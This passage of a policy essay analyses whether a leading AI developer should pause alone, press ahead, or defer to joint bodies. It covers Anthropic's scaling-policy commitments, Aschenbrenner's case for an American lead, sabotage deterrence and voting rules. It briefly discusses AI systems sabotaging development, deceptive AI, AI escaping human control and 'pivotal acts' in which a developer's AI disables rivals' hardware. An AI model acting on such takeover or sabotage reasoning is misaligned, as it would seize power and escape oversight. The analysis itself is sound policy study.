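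He was writing in February 2026 and allowed that this could change, and some of it has. By July, Axios was quoting Altman as saying that developers "may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could adjust. OpenAI still kept releasing stronger models all autumn. The argument also requires only one uncooperative company within reach of the leader, so a change in OpenAI's position would not be enough to defeat it.

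The third reason is what Karnofsky calls the *grey zone*. People who designed these policies in 2023 imagined a single danger threshold, which a company would reach early enough to stop in time but late enough for the evidence to persuade governments. He now thinks there is a wide gap between when a company can no longer show that a risk is low and when it can show anyone else that the risk is high. For example, in May 2025 Anthropic strengthened its safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models would not help novices to produce chemical or biological weapons. Nine months later, after much work, including a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that they would.

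If Anthropic had paused in May 2025 to raise the alarm, it would have spent the next nine months unable to justify the pause to anyone who doubted it. Karnofsky expects that outsiders would have thought the company deluded, and that rivals would have found it easier to recruit staff and raise money. An unconditional promise forces a company to stop just as it enters the grey zone, when it has the least evidence to justify stopping.

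The width of the zone seems to depend on the risk. For hacking it was narrow, because Anthropic could publish the flaws Mythos found and other companies could check them. It is wider for the risk that AI research speeds up beyond human control. In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. A company that had promised to stop at that threshold might have had to stop while its outside reviewer was telling the public that the danger was low.

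Karnofsky can imagine circumstances in which a developer pausing alone would be the best way to sound the alarm. But those circumstances depend on the politics of the moment and on who would find the evidence convincing, and he doubts that anyone can describe them well enough in advance to promise a pause.

### What Anthropic plans and what it recommends

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates the measures Anthropic expects to take regardless of other companies from those it thinks every frontier developer would have to take to keep catastrophic risks low. Before version 3, the policy combined the two. Anthropic promises to promote the second set of measures by setting an example, working on unsolved technical problems and lobbying, but it states that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

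The two lists differ most for AI that can automate research. Anthropic recommends that a developer of such AI make a strong argument that neither a team backed by a leading state nor an insider, including the chief executive, could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. The developer should also show that the models are unlikely to cause one on their own. This would probably require what the RAND Corporation calls Security Level 4, which Williams and Freund describe as protection against theft by state-level adversaries.

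Anthropic's own plan for the same threshold is to fund unconventional security research, test its models' alignment systematically, and log all critical development activity so that AI can search the logs for sabotage by people or other AI systems. It also plans to build an internal team that is better than outsiders at finding ways round its safeguards, and to report publicly on all this work. Anthropic could do all of this and still be unable to make the argument it recommends.

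Some of this work has gone well. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that on 6 October 2026 the company finished an automated system for attacking its own biological weapons filters, almost three months before the target date. The goal was for the system to match the combined efforts of hundreds of outside bug hunters, and Anthropic had been only moderately confident of reaching it. This is the kind of goal Karnofsky had in mind, although Anthropic both set it and decided that it had been met.

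Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic has also changed its starting point for future models. It used to start from strong safeguards, which it could weaken if rivals were careless. It now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals are careful or far behind. It has not lowered any safeguard already in place.

### The three commitments in Appendix A

The policy lists the conditions in Appendix A, where two of the three commitments concern "highly capable" models. Anthropic sets a high bar for these. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic will also consider the bar met if it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, automated research is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling means two years of progress in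 one year. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and a doubled rate would give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

The first commitment applies when Anthropic has a clear lead, meaning that it has built or is about to build a highly capable model and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon do the same. Anthropic must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, along the lines of its recommendations for the industry. It will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make that argument or no longer believes that it has a significant lead.

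The second applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that *all* competitors who have such a model, or soon will, can make strong arguments for safety. Anthropic must then match or exceed their overall level of protection, as far as it can tell what that is, and delay until it does.

The third commitment is weaker and applies to models of any capability. If a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up, but it does not promise to delay anything in the meantime. Williams and Freund like this commitment, which they think supports a race to the top, and hope other companies will copy it.

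No commitment covers the case where a close rival is careless, which is probably the most likely case when leads are as short as they are in late 2026. Anthropic has said since April that it remains free to pause in cases the appendix does not cover, and that it would strongly consider doing so.

### A nine-month lead that shrinks to two

Suppose Anthropic concludes in January that its next model will be highly capable, and has clear evidence that its nearest rival is nine months behind. Anthropic expects to need a year to develop a strong argument that the model is safe. The first commitment applies, so Anthropic waits. If the rival progresses as expected, Anthropic's lead is down to two months by August.

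By then the duty to delay has almost certainly lapsed, since a rival two months away will have such a model soon. It may have lapsed much earlier, because Anthropic has never said how many months count as "significant". If L is the lead at the start and s is the smallest lead that Anthropic would call significant, the policy can require a delay of at most L − s. The rival may also speed up, and if it doubles its pace in January, the nine-month lead immediately becomes four and a half months.

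| Smallest lead that counts as significant | Longest required delay at the rival's expected pace | Longest required delay if the rival doubles its pace |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 7 months | 2.5 months |
| 4 months | 5 months | 0.5 months |
| 6 months | 3 months | None |

Anthropic does not have to wait the full year in any of these cases. It also needs clear evidence about what rivals can do before it enters the commitment, but it can leave as soon as it no longer believes it has a lead.

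Anthropic's obligations in August depend on its competitors. If the rival can make a strong argument for safety, the second commitment applies, and Anthropic must wait until it is at least as well protected. If the rival cannot, Anthropic may resume before finishing its own argument. It may also do so if there are two rivals and only one can make a strong argument, because the second commitment applies only when all of them can.

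Anthropic makes these judgements itself. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, interprets the policy and, with the chief executive, makes the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. But if Anthropic's case for resuming relies heavily on the argument that other companies' systems are dangerous anyway, the risk report must be approved by both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to account. Anthropic must also explain how it compares with its competitors and what it has done to promote regulation. If it removes important information from the public version of the report, at least one outside reviewer must assess the full version. The reviewer has 30 days to comment, however, and may finish after Anthropic has resumed.

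### The clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause resembling Anthropic's old exception to its Preparedness Framework, its equivalent of the RSP. Before relaxing its requirements in response to a careless rival, OpenAI would have to confirm that the situation had changed, publicly admit the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

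These conditions are stricter than a right to match a careless competitor, and the public admission is valuable. But the test of overall risk is weaker than it sounds, because each additional dangerous system adds less risk than the one before. Several companies could lower their safeguards, and each could truthfully report that it had added little risk.

The clause may not last. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was replacing the framework because its Astra model was close to a critical threshold for hacking. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* adds that much of the document dates from 2023. When OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that Astra had met the threshold, it was still linking to the April 2025 version of the framework.

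Google DeepMind took a position close to Anthropic's current one a year before Anthropic did. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too. It reasoned that some safeguards do much less good if only one company applies them. For example, if one company guards its model's weights, thieves can steal an equally capable model from a less careful company.

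OpenAI made a different conditional promise in its 2018 Charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The Charter suggested a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. This promise restrains the company that is behind, so a leader that could rely on it could slow down without fearing that its closest rival would overtake it. That would remove much of the reason for Anthropic's conditions. But OpenAI decides which projects are value-aligned and how close they are, and it left the details to case-by-case agreements. It was still competing with Anthropic at the end of 2026.

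### Objections and replies

Events in November 2026 gave the sceptics a test of Appendix A. Zinner reports that on 10 November, in a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its threshold for automated research. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. The day before, it had judged that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, though it was uncertain. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications.

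On a plain reading, neither of the commitments to delay applies. Anthropic can hardly have clear evidence that no competitor will soon build such a model when OpenAI is at about the same level. It also can't easily have strong evidence that all its competitors can show their models are safe, when OpenAI's own chief scientist considers alignment unsolved. So Anthropic is not obliged to delay, even though the capability that the appendix was written for may be about to arrive. The pretraining delay Anthropic announced later that month was voluntary.

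Karnofsky regards the appendix as a statement of intent with little upside or downside, and thinks that solving the coordination problem would take a different kind of mechanism. He decided against a stricter version, in which Anthropic would promise to pause unless it had evidence that its rivals were careful, because Anthropic cannot see most of what they do internally. It might have to pause, at great harm to itself, when nobody thought pausing would help. He expects that if Anthropic found a way to rule out catastrophic harm from misaligned models, it would publish the evidence or show it to competitors privately. If they all did the same, the second commitment could begin to have force.

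A separate objection is that Anthropic judges its own position. The dispute about the summer's models shows how close these judgements can be. In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration of its research below the threshold of a factor of two. METR, which had access to the unredacted report, calculated that its figures implied 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. By early November, though, METR's Ajeya Cotra thought that Anthropic had already crossed it, according to a quotation in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic announced its own decision a few days later. Outsiders can't check the basis for that decision, because Anthropic has withheld some of its forecasts for future models.

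The announcement is also some evidence for Karnofsky's first argument. Anthropic declared that it had crossed its most serious threshold just before its shares went on sale, and it might have been much slower to do so if the declaration had obliged it to stop work. A sceptic could reply that the announcement was easy to make because it had so few consequences. Both points are probably true, and Anthropic also had a legal reason to be candid in a prospectus.

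Amodei has made one promise that does not mention rivals. In November he wrote that if Anthropic came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". This promise also depends on the company's own belief. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz sees no explanation of why Amodei thinks Anthropic would notice in time.

A company can also easily rewrite its policy. Anthropic's board can approve changes after consulting the Trust, and it approved five versions between February and July 2026. Under the July revision, the research threshold does not count as crossed if AI is greatly speeding up progress but other factors are slowing it down, so that the overall rate stays constant. Anthropic reasonably argued that such a trend need not accelerate, but it made the change a week before the date on which METR later found it plausible that the threshold had been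 crossed.

Karnofsky answers that revision is slower than it looks, since version 3 took about a year of effort. He accepts significant responsibility for the change, and he acknowledges that Anthropic is responsible for letting people believe it had bound itself to pause. But he wants critics to judge each change on its merits, without assuming that loosening a commitment is wrong in itself. This is a sensible way to treat a plan for a company's own staff, who can work towards a goal even if it may change next year. It does not help a rival that is deciding whether to hold back in return, because a promise is useful to the rival only if it still holds when the company that made it would prefer to do something else.

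Rivals may also take the rewrite as permission to weaken their own policies. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz asks why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't. Even so, Mowshowitz would rather Anthropic retreat from the promise openly than break it silently later.

Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, came to a similar view after an initially negative reaction. They think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept its promise and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise on paper and later used the exception, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk it was adding. The third option, which it took and they prefer, was to drop the promise, explain why and publish more about its risks. They think this makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, but they had already doubted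 that it would ever pause.

They are less satisfied with what replaced the promise. Anthropic sets its own goals, assesses its own progress and decides what to redact, so it is largely "grading its own homework". They argue that it could have made more promises that do not depend on anyone else, such as minimum staffing for safety work or a rule that the board must approve any model above a certain capability. A company could keep these promises whether its lead was nine months or two months.

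## The case for pressing ahead and using the lead

A developer that is only two months ahead can promise very little without risking its lead. People who favour pressing ahead alone conclude that the leader should extend its lead before it does anything else. They see a lead as a reserve of time for safety, which a careful developer builds up while AI is still fairly harmless and uses once it becomes dangerous. On this view, a leader that slows down early wastes months it will need later.

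### How the argument works

The case for pressing ahead depends heavily on who is in second place. If the nearest rival is a hostile government or a careless company, the world loses a great deal when that rival takes the lead. In the earlier calculation of when a lone pause is worth the risk, R, the chance of a good outcome under the rival, is then far below L.

Advocates also doubt that a joint body could be ready in time. Governments take years to negotiate treaties, and a country can sign one and cheat. Inspection also increases the risk of leaks, because it shows a leader's models and methods to more outsiders.

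The most attractive part of the case is that a leader could use powerful AI to protect everyone else. Something like this happened when Anthropic held back its Mythos model, which gave banks time to fix weaknesses in their software. In May 2026 the US Treasury was working with the 11 largest banks on these fixes and planned to do the same for smaller ones, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Advocates hope that stronger systems could also protect people against engineered diseases or another developer's runaway AI.

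The plan works only if three conditions hold. First, the leader has to keep its lead, even though its own releases help its pursuers. Second, there has to be useful alignment work that it can finish within that lead. Third, it has to stop and do that work when its models are most valuable. If each condition had a 70 per cent chance of holding and the three were independent, the plan would succeed about a third of the time.

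### Aschenbrenner's case for an American lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known version of the argument in *The Free World Must Prevail* (June 2024), one part of his 165-page essay *Situational Awareness*. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 after he raised security concerns, according to course material from Aalborg University.

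Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to decide who has military power. He cites the Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition had weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because AI researchers would compress decades of weapons development into a few years. Such a lead might even let the leader find and destroy a rival's nuclear forces.

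This is also why he calls a safety treaty "fanciful". When the United States and the Soviet Union cut their arsenals in the 1980s, each still had thousands of warheads, so a side that secretly built more would have gained little. Cheating on an AI treaty would gain a country far more if a lead of a few months is enough to dominate everyone else. He thinks each side would expect the other to cheat, and would therefore cheat first.

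His alternative is a long lead. With a two-month lead, he says, the United States would almost certainly race through the most dangerous period without stopping to check anything. With two years, it could "cash in" part of the lead, perhaps by delaying for six months or by moving a large share of its computing power to alignment. Once it was clear that America would win, it would offer China and others a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in their affairs if they accepted limits on dangerous AI. His model is the nuclear non-proliferation regime, which offered countries help with civilian nuclear power and was backed by American military strength.

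The United States does not have the lead Aschenbrenner wanted. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who hailed Mythos as a step that would keep America ahead of China, put the American lead at just three to six months, the Miami Herald reported. By Aschenbrenner's standard, that is much closer to a lead that leaves no margin for safety than to one that leaves some.

He did foresee that rivals would close the gap by taking American work as well as by doing their own, but he worried mainly about spies stealing algorithms or model weights. US agencies say Chinese companies have used distillation since at least late 2024, according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. Securing a company's buildings and staff would not stop distillation, because the copier only has to ask the models questions.

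*Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of his forecasts, finds that he did better on computing and energy than on politics. He expected Washington to take over the leading AI companies and tighten security. Instead there have been commercial deals, and export controls are looser than he expected. The review adds that research on deceptive behaviour in AI models has weakened his optimism about safety. Since 2024 he has also founded an AI investment fund that manages more than $1.5 billion, which gives him a financial interest in the technology's growth, although he made his argument before founding it.

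### The Trump administration's position

The US government has adopted the goal of winning, but not most of Aschenbrenner's plan for what to do after that. The president prefers the term "super intelligence", or SI, to "artificial intelligence", and by November 2026 the website that carries the White House's *ICYMI* (2026) listed "Lead the World in SI" first among its priorities.

Bessent has given the clearest reasons for pressing ahead. He told an audience in September that there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won, and that America's defence budget could not make up for losing. NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* quotes him as saying, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause." He was partly trying to win over Americans who object to data centres near their homes, which may explain some of the dramatic language. But he made a similar case to a congressional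 committee, saying it mattered whether "the good guys or the bad guys" had the technology (Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*).

His second reason concerns joint bodies. He told the committee that if the large AI companies captured their regulators, innovation would stop, and that the government should support open models instead. This is a reasonable worry about rules that market leaders help to write. But supporting open models is hard to reconcile with the aim of staying ahead, because anyone can download them, including the Chinese developers whom Bessent accused at the same hearing of stealing from American ones.

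President Trump's position has moved a little. On 14 September, two days after Amodei called for a slowdown, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that the government already had tremendous criminal and regulatory power over AI companies (Republic World's *'WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!'*). Around the same time, he told the head of Nvidia that the idea of an AI takeover was a hoax. In November, after Democrats won the midterm elections, he told *60 Minutes* that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not put the country in "a deep second position" behind China (Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*). About ten days later, he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that SI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but that the United States would not allow any "globalist regulation" of it (The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads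 In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026)).

The administration accepts some safeguards and has opened a dialogue with China on testing and incidents. In May, Bessent said he doubted these talks would happen if China were ahead. He planned to put American practices and values into AI first and then spread them to the world. This is a small version of the deal Aschenbrenner wanted to offer from a winning position, but the United States is offering it with a lead of months.

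"China won't pause" is a good answer to the few people who want the United States to stop alone and stay stopped. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue, one speaker keeps proposing a pause that both countries would verify, and the other keeps attacking a pause by America alone. To rebut the case for a mutual pause, Bessent would need to show that China would refuse one or cheat on it, and his remarks do not address this.

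### Whether a leader would stop to spend its lead

Advocates have said much more about how to gain a lead than about when to use it. The incentive to keep going is probably strongest just when stopping would do the most good. If AI has made research four times as fast, a three-month pause gives up a year of ordinary progress. That much progress could decide who dominates militarily, by Aschenbrenner's account. The leader may also have no clear warning to act on, for the reasons Karnofsky gives in describing the grey zone.

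A rough model shows what the decision depends on. Let r be the leader's estimate of the remaining risk of losing control of its AI. Suppose that each month of safety work removes a fraction a of that risk, and adds d to the chance that a rival wins. Let c be how bad the leader thinks a rival's win would be, where losing control counts as 1. Another month of pausing is worth it to the leader only if

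a × r > c × d.

In the table, each month removes a tenth of the remaining risk and adds one percentage point to the rival's chances. These numbers are illustrations, not estimates.

| Leader's initial estimate of the risk | Pause if a rival's win is half as bad as losing control | Pause if equally bad | Pause if twice as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 months | 7 months | None |
| 10% | 7 months | None | None |
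| 5% | None | None | None |

The people most eager to build up a lead tend to be those who most fear the rival, which puts them on the right of the table. A president who thinks an AI takeover is a hoax falls below the bottom row. Fear of the rival makes the lead seem vital and using it up seem foolish, so the lead could go unused even if everyone acts in good faith.

Aschenbrenner has a fair answer, which is that each month of pausing helps the rival less when the lead is longer. If the lead were so long that a month's pause added only a quarter of a percentage point to the rival's chances, a leader who put the risk at 10 per cent and feared both outcomes equally would pause for 14 months instead of not at all. That supports his preference for a two-year lead over a two-month one, but it does not help much with the leads that exist in 2026.

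What leaders have done so far gives a little support to both sides. Anthropic used a little of its lead for safety when it delayed pretraining, and it promises in its Appendix A to use more if the lead is ever clear. The US government, which has a larger lead, has not named any finding that would make it stop.

Companies have long made their own version of this argument. Before the 2024 election, Altman argued that the "nations and technologists who have a lead" had a responsibility to use it to keep democratic AI ahead of authoritarian AI, according to Freethink's *How AI is being drafted for a digital cold war*. The argument is weaker for a company than for a country because a company's closest rival is usually another American company. If it stops for two months, a competitor in the same city is more likely to overtake it than a Chinese developer is.

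### Pivotal acts

A leader could protect its lead by permanently preventing others from catching up. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called such a decisive move a *pivotal act*. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), he argued that one developer's caution cannot save the world, since a less careful developer will build the same thing soon afterwards. The careful developer would have to use its AI to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. His usual example was an AI that destroys all the world's graphics processors, the chips that developers train AI on. He said he did not advocate this and meant it as a rough guide to how powerful the AI would have to be.

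One advantage of the idea over Aschenbrenner's plan is that the leader needs to keep its lead only until it acts. But the leader has to trust its AI with an enormous task when, by assumption, nobody has had long to check whether the AI is safe.

AI safety researcher Andrew Critch objected in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) that merely planning such an act does harm. Rivals and governments have good reason to fear a company that intends to shut down everyone else's AI by force, and they may rush to build their own system first or try to stop the company. The plan may also damage trust inside the company, since staff who accept the use of force against outsiders have reason to wonder what their colleagues would do to them. Critch accepts that the world may need to stop dangerous projects everywhere, but denies that this means an AI company should do it. The company could show others how dangerous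 the technology is and leave enforcement to governments.

A defender of pivotal acts would reply that governments may not be persuaded in time, and the grey zone gives that reply some force. If a careless developer were going to destroy the world in six months, frightening rivals would be a minor harm by comparison. But a company would need to be very sure of this, and it would be judging whether its own actions were justified. Critch's objection also applies to a leader that plans no pivotal act, because rivals cannot see its intentions and have to guess from its capabilities. Yudkowsky himself now argues that enough major powers should agree to halt together, so that no country falls behind by stopping.

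### Sabotage and attack

States have more ways to respond than companies do. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, argue that a state that tried to seize AI dominance would provoke its rivals to sabotage it. A rival could begin by spying, then secretly tamper with training, and later openly hack data centres or the power plants that supply them. As a last resort, it could bomb the data centres. A national project the size of the Manhattan Project would be hard to hide, and rival states would have no reason to wait for it to succeed.

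The three authors call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Each side holds back from a bid for dominance because it expects the other to wreck the attempt. The authors think this already roughly describes relations between the great powers, and they want governments to make the standoff more stable. They still want the United States to compete, and they recommend that it strengthen its own chip manufacturing and keep advanced chips away from terrorists and hostile states.

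Victor Gao, vice-president of the Centre for China and Globalisation, a think tank, said in 2026 that China would never allow any country to achieve AI dominance, and suggested that China's control of rare earth metals would help prevent it. He was not speaking for the government, and he was describing economic pressure, which is very different from an attack on a data centre.

Aschenbrenner concedes that there would be a strong incentive to disable enemy computing clusters before one side pulls irreversibly ahead, but he hopes that a generous deal would prevent a last-ditch attack. The timing is a problem because he would make the offer once rivals know they cannot win, and they have the most reason to strike just before that, while sabotage could still change the result. An earlier offer might avoid the attack, but it would have to be a bargain between rivals who could both still win.

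Advocates of pressing ahead can also reply that MAIM may not work. Barnett and Scher doubt its stability, though they also oppose racing. Each project's security would have to be tight enough to keep its models from terrorists, yet loose enough for other governments to see its progress and interfere. Frontier training currently takes many thousands of advanced chips, which makes it fairly easy to detect and disrupt, but that could change. A country with nuclear weapons can also threaten to retaliate against anyone who attacks its data centres, though that threat is less useful against sabotage that looks like an ordinary software failure.

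A country might also attack because it misjudged who was ahead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that governments can count missiles but not AI capability. Two countries could each believe they would win a war, or one could fear that its nuclear deterrent was about to become useless. The paper cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligent attempt to disarm a nuclear power. If Fearon is right, Aschenbrenner overstates what the winner would gain, but a frightened government might still strike first.

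### Losing control, and who would hold it

Rendall and colleagues see war and being overtaken as familiar dangers of arms races. They say an AI race adds a new one, because both sides could lose if racing leads them to neglect safety and the resulting AI escapes human control. They also argue that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, so the United States may create the race it is trying to win. *Against Aschenbrenner* similarly argues that Aschenbrenner's essay helps bring about the dangerous world it claims to describe.

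In 2024, Aschenbrenner thought China was behind because it had not yet tried very hard, and he wanted the United States to plan for a full Chinese effort once AI's economic and military value became obvious. Chinese companies have since become serious competitors. That fits his forecast, but companies selling cheap models are weak evidence that the Chinese state is racing to build superintelligence. He also relies on a long lead to address loss of control, arguing that a country far ahead has time to be careful. This works only if the leader does slow down and a few months of extra work are enough. Anyone who expects alignment to take many years should doubt that any realistic lead is long enough.

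Success would also be dangerous, because it would put extraordinary power in very few hands. Aschenbrenner describes this danger in dictatorships, where robot soldiers and police who always obey would remove the risk of a coup or revolt, and a ruler could hold power indefinitely. Such machines could also be used in a democracy. He answers that America has a constitution designed to divide power and correct mistakes, and that he trusts this more than he trusts the Chinese Communist Party. Many people who fear both governments would make the same choice.

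But that answer depends on the checks surviving. Cash (2026), in *All Hail the Superior Intelligence?*, worries that President Trump seems to believe he alone should govern AI. A president who describes himself as the only guardrail AI needs is asking for undivided power. A private company that carried out a pivotal act would face even fewer checks. Advocates can fairly reply that a global body able to halt AI everywhere would be powerful too. Even Barnett and Scher, who favour a halt, rate its risk of locking in bad government as medium, though they rate the risk from a national project higher.

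### Export controls as common ground

People who want to press ahead and people who want to slow down agree on more than their public arguments suggest. Both want the leading companies to protect their models from theft, and many on both sides want to keep advanced chips from China. Aschenbrenner called the American chip controls "incredibly prescient". Bessent told Congress it was very important to deny other countries the most advanced chips. Amodei argued in early 2026 that such controls would slow authoritarian countries by a few years, and that democracies could use that time to build AI more carefully. Alberto similarly argues that the West could follow Amodei's September plan without losing its dominance, because China is so far behind.

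In the model above, export controls lower d, the amount that each month of pausing adds to a rival's chances. This creates *slack*, which a government can use for safety or for a bigger lead. Someone who thinks AI is fairly safe and someone who thinks it is very dangerous can therefore support the same controls and disagree only later, about how to use the slack.

The slack may not last. Aschenbrenner himself thought China could make good enough chips with older manufacturing methods and offset their inefficiency by building power stations faster than America does. Export controls also work only if governments keep them. In May, when CNBC asked Bessent about approvals for Nvidia's H200, an advanced AI chip, he said he had no knowledge of them and that the Commerce Department made such decisions. An administration that sells advanced chips to its main rival gives up some of the lead it says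 it must protect, and leaves less time for anyone who later wants to slow down.

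## The case for deciding through joint bodies

A leading developer controls only its own models, however far ahead it is. People who favour joint bodies therefore care most about rules that apply to every developer near the frontier.

Suppose five developers each have an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^5, or 9.6 per cent. If the most careful developer eliminates its own risk, the total falls only to 7.8 per cent. If all five halve their risk, it falls to 4.9 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, but a company that accounts for a modest share of the danger can do little to reduce it alone. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Amodei similarly argues that a single company breaking its voluntary commitments is enough to put the public at risk.

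Careful companies also have a commercial reason to want shared rules. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman complain that they increasingly make important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. They say pausing their most capable models in September hurt OpenAI competitively. If every developer had to meet the same standard, companies would lose less ground by being careful.

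Even a leader that judged the pace of AI perfectly would be choosing for billions of people who had no say, which raises the question of who has the right to decide. Some of the lawmakers who might give those people a say don't want to wait for legislation. In September 2026, the lead sponsors of AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California called on companies to negotiate a joint pacing framework immediately, with outsiders able to verify it. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) wrote that they also wanted laws, but that AI would probably advance faster than governments could act.

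### The unilateralist's curse

Developers can disagree honestly about whether a model is safe, and if each is free to act, the most optimistic one decides. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, named this the *unilateralist's curse*. It arises when each member of a group can take a step that affects everyone and relies on its own judgement of whether the step is good. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported one or two dozen wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done the same and had not, but one person who thought a few rabbits would do little harm was enough.

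Nobody in the group has to be selfish or biased for this to happen. Let p be the chance that one member wrongly judges a harmful step to be good. If N members judge independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose five developers each independently have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous release safe. The chance that at least one releases is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41 per cent. With ten developers it is 65 per cent. Rendall and colleagues, who think the unilateralist's curse may apply to the AI race, cite a 2020 study that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries. Few of these could afford to train a frontier model, but the number of developers able to release a dangerous one grows as followers catch up, so the curse gets worse as leads get shorter.

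The curse applies to releasing a model or advancing the frontier, which one developer can do alone, but not to holding back. If one developer wrongly withholds a safe model, the other four can still release theirs. The public loses the benefits only if all five make the same mistake. If each has a 10 per cent chance of making it, this happens once in 100,000 cases. A leader that is unsure about a model therefore does the public less harm by wrongly waiting than by wrongly going ahead.

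A joint body can create the opposite problem, because one mistaken member can block a safe model if every member has to approve a release. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. The table shows how often different approval rules give the wrong result when each of five members misjudges a model 10 per cent of the time.

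| Rule | Chance that a dangerous model goes ahead | Chance that a safe model does not |
|---|---|---|
| Any one member can go ahead | 41% | 0.001% |
| Three of five must approve | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Four of five must approve | 0.05% | 8% |
| All five must approve | 0.001% | 41% |

The best voting rule depends on how much worse it is to release a dangerous model than to block a safe one. If safe and dangerous models are equally common, three votes are enough when a wrong release is up to nine times as bad as a wrong refusal. Between nine and 729 times, the body should require four votes, and above that all five. If a wrong release is more than about 59,000 times as bad, even a unanimous vote isn't enough to justify release. People who fear extinction and people who mainly fear losing new medicines could therefore agree on the facts and still want different voting rules.

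These figures assume that members make independent mistakes, which is doubtful for AI developers because they hire from the same pool of researchers, run similar tests and often use the same outside evaluators. If all five always made the same mistake, they would behave like a single developer, and a dangerous model would go ahead 10 per cent of the time under any rule. Correlated errors therefore reduce both the unilateralist's curse and the benefit of deciding jointly.

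For example, suppose the five developers all rely on the same test half the time, which is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and otherwise judge independently. If each can act alone, the chance of a dangerous release falls from 41 to about 25 per cent. But the chance that a majority vote approves a dangerous model rises from 0.9 to 5.4 per cent, and requiring all five to approve only reduces that to 5 per cent.

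Adding more members does not solve this problem. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates 14 advisers who are each right 70 per cent of the time. If their errors were independent, all 14 would be wrong together about once in 20 million cases. With an underlying correlation of 0.5 between their judgements, this happened in about 1.5 per cent of cases. A joint body would do better to recruit members who make different mistakes. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) describes a 1992 result by Ladha that groups with opposing tendencies can make a majority more accurate even if some voters are poorly informed. A sceptical academic or a foreign testing institute might therefore be more useful than a sixth AI company.

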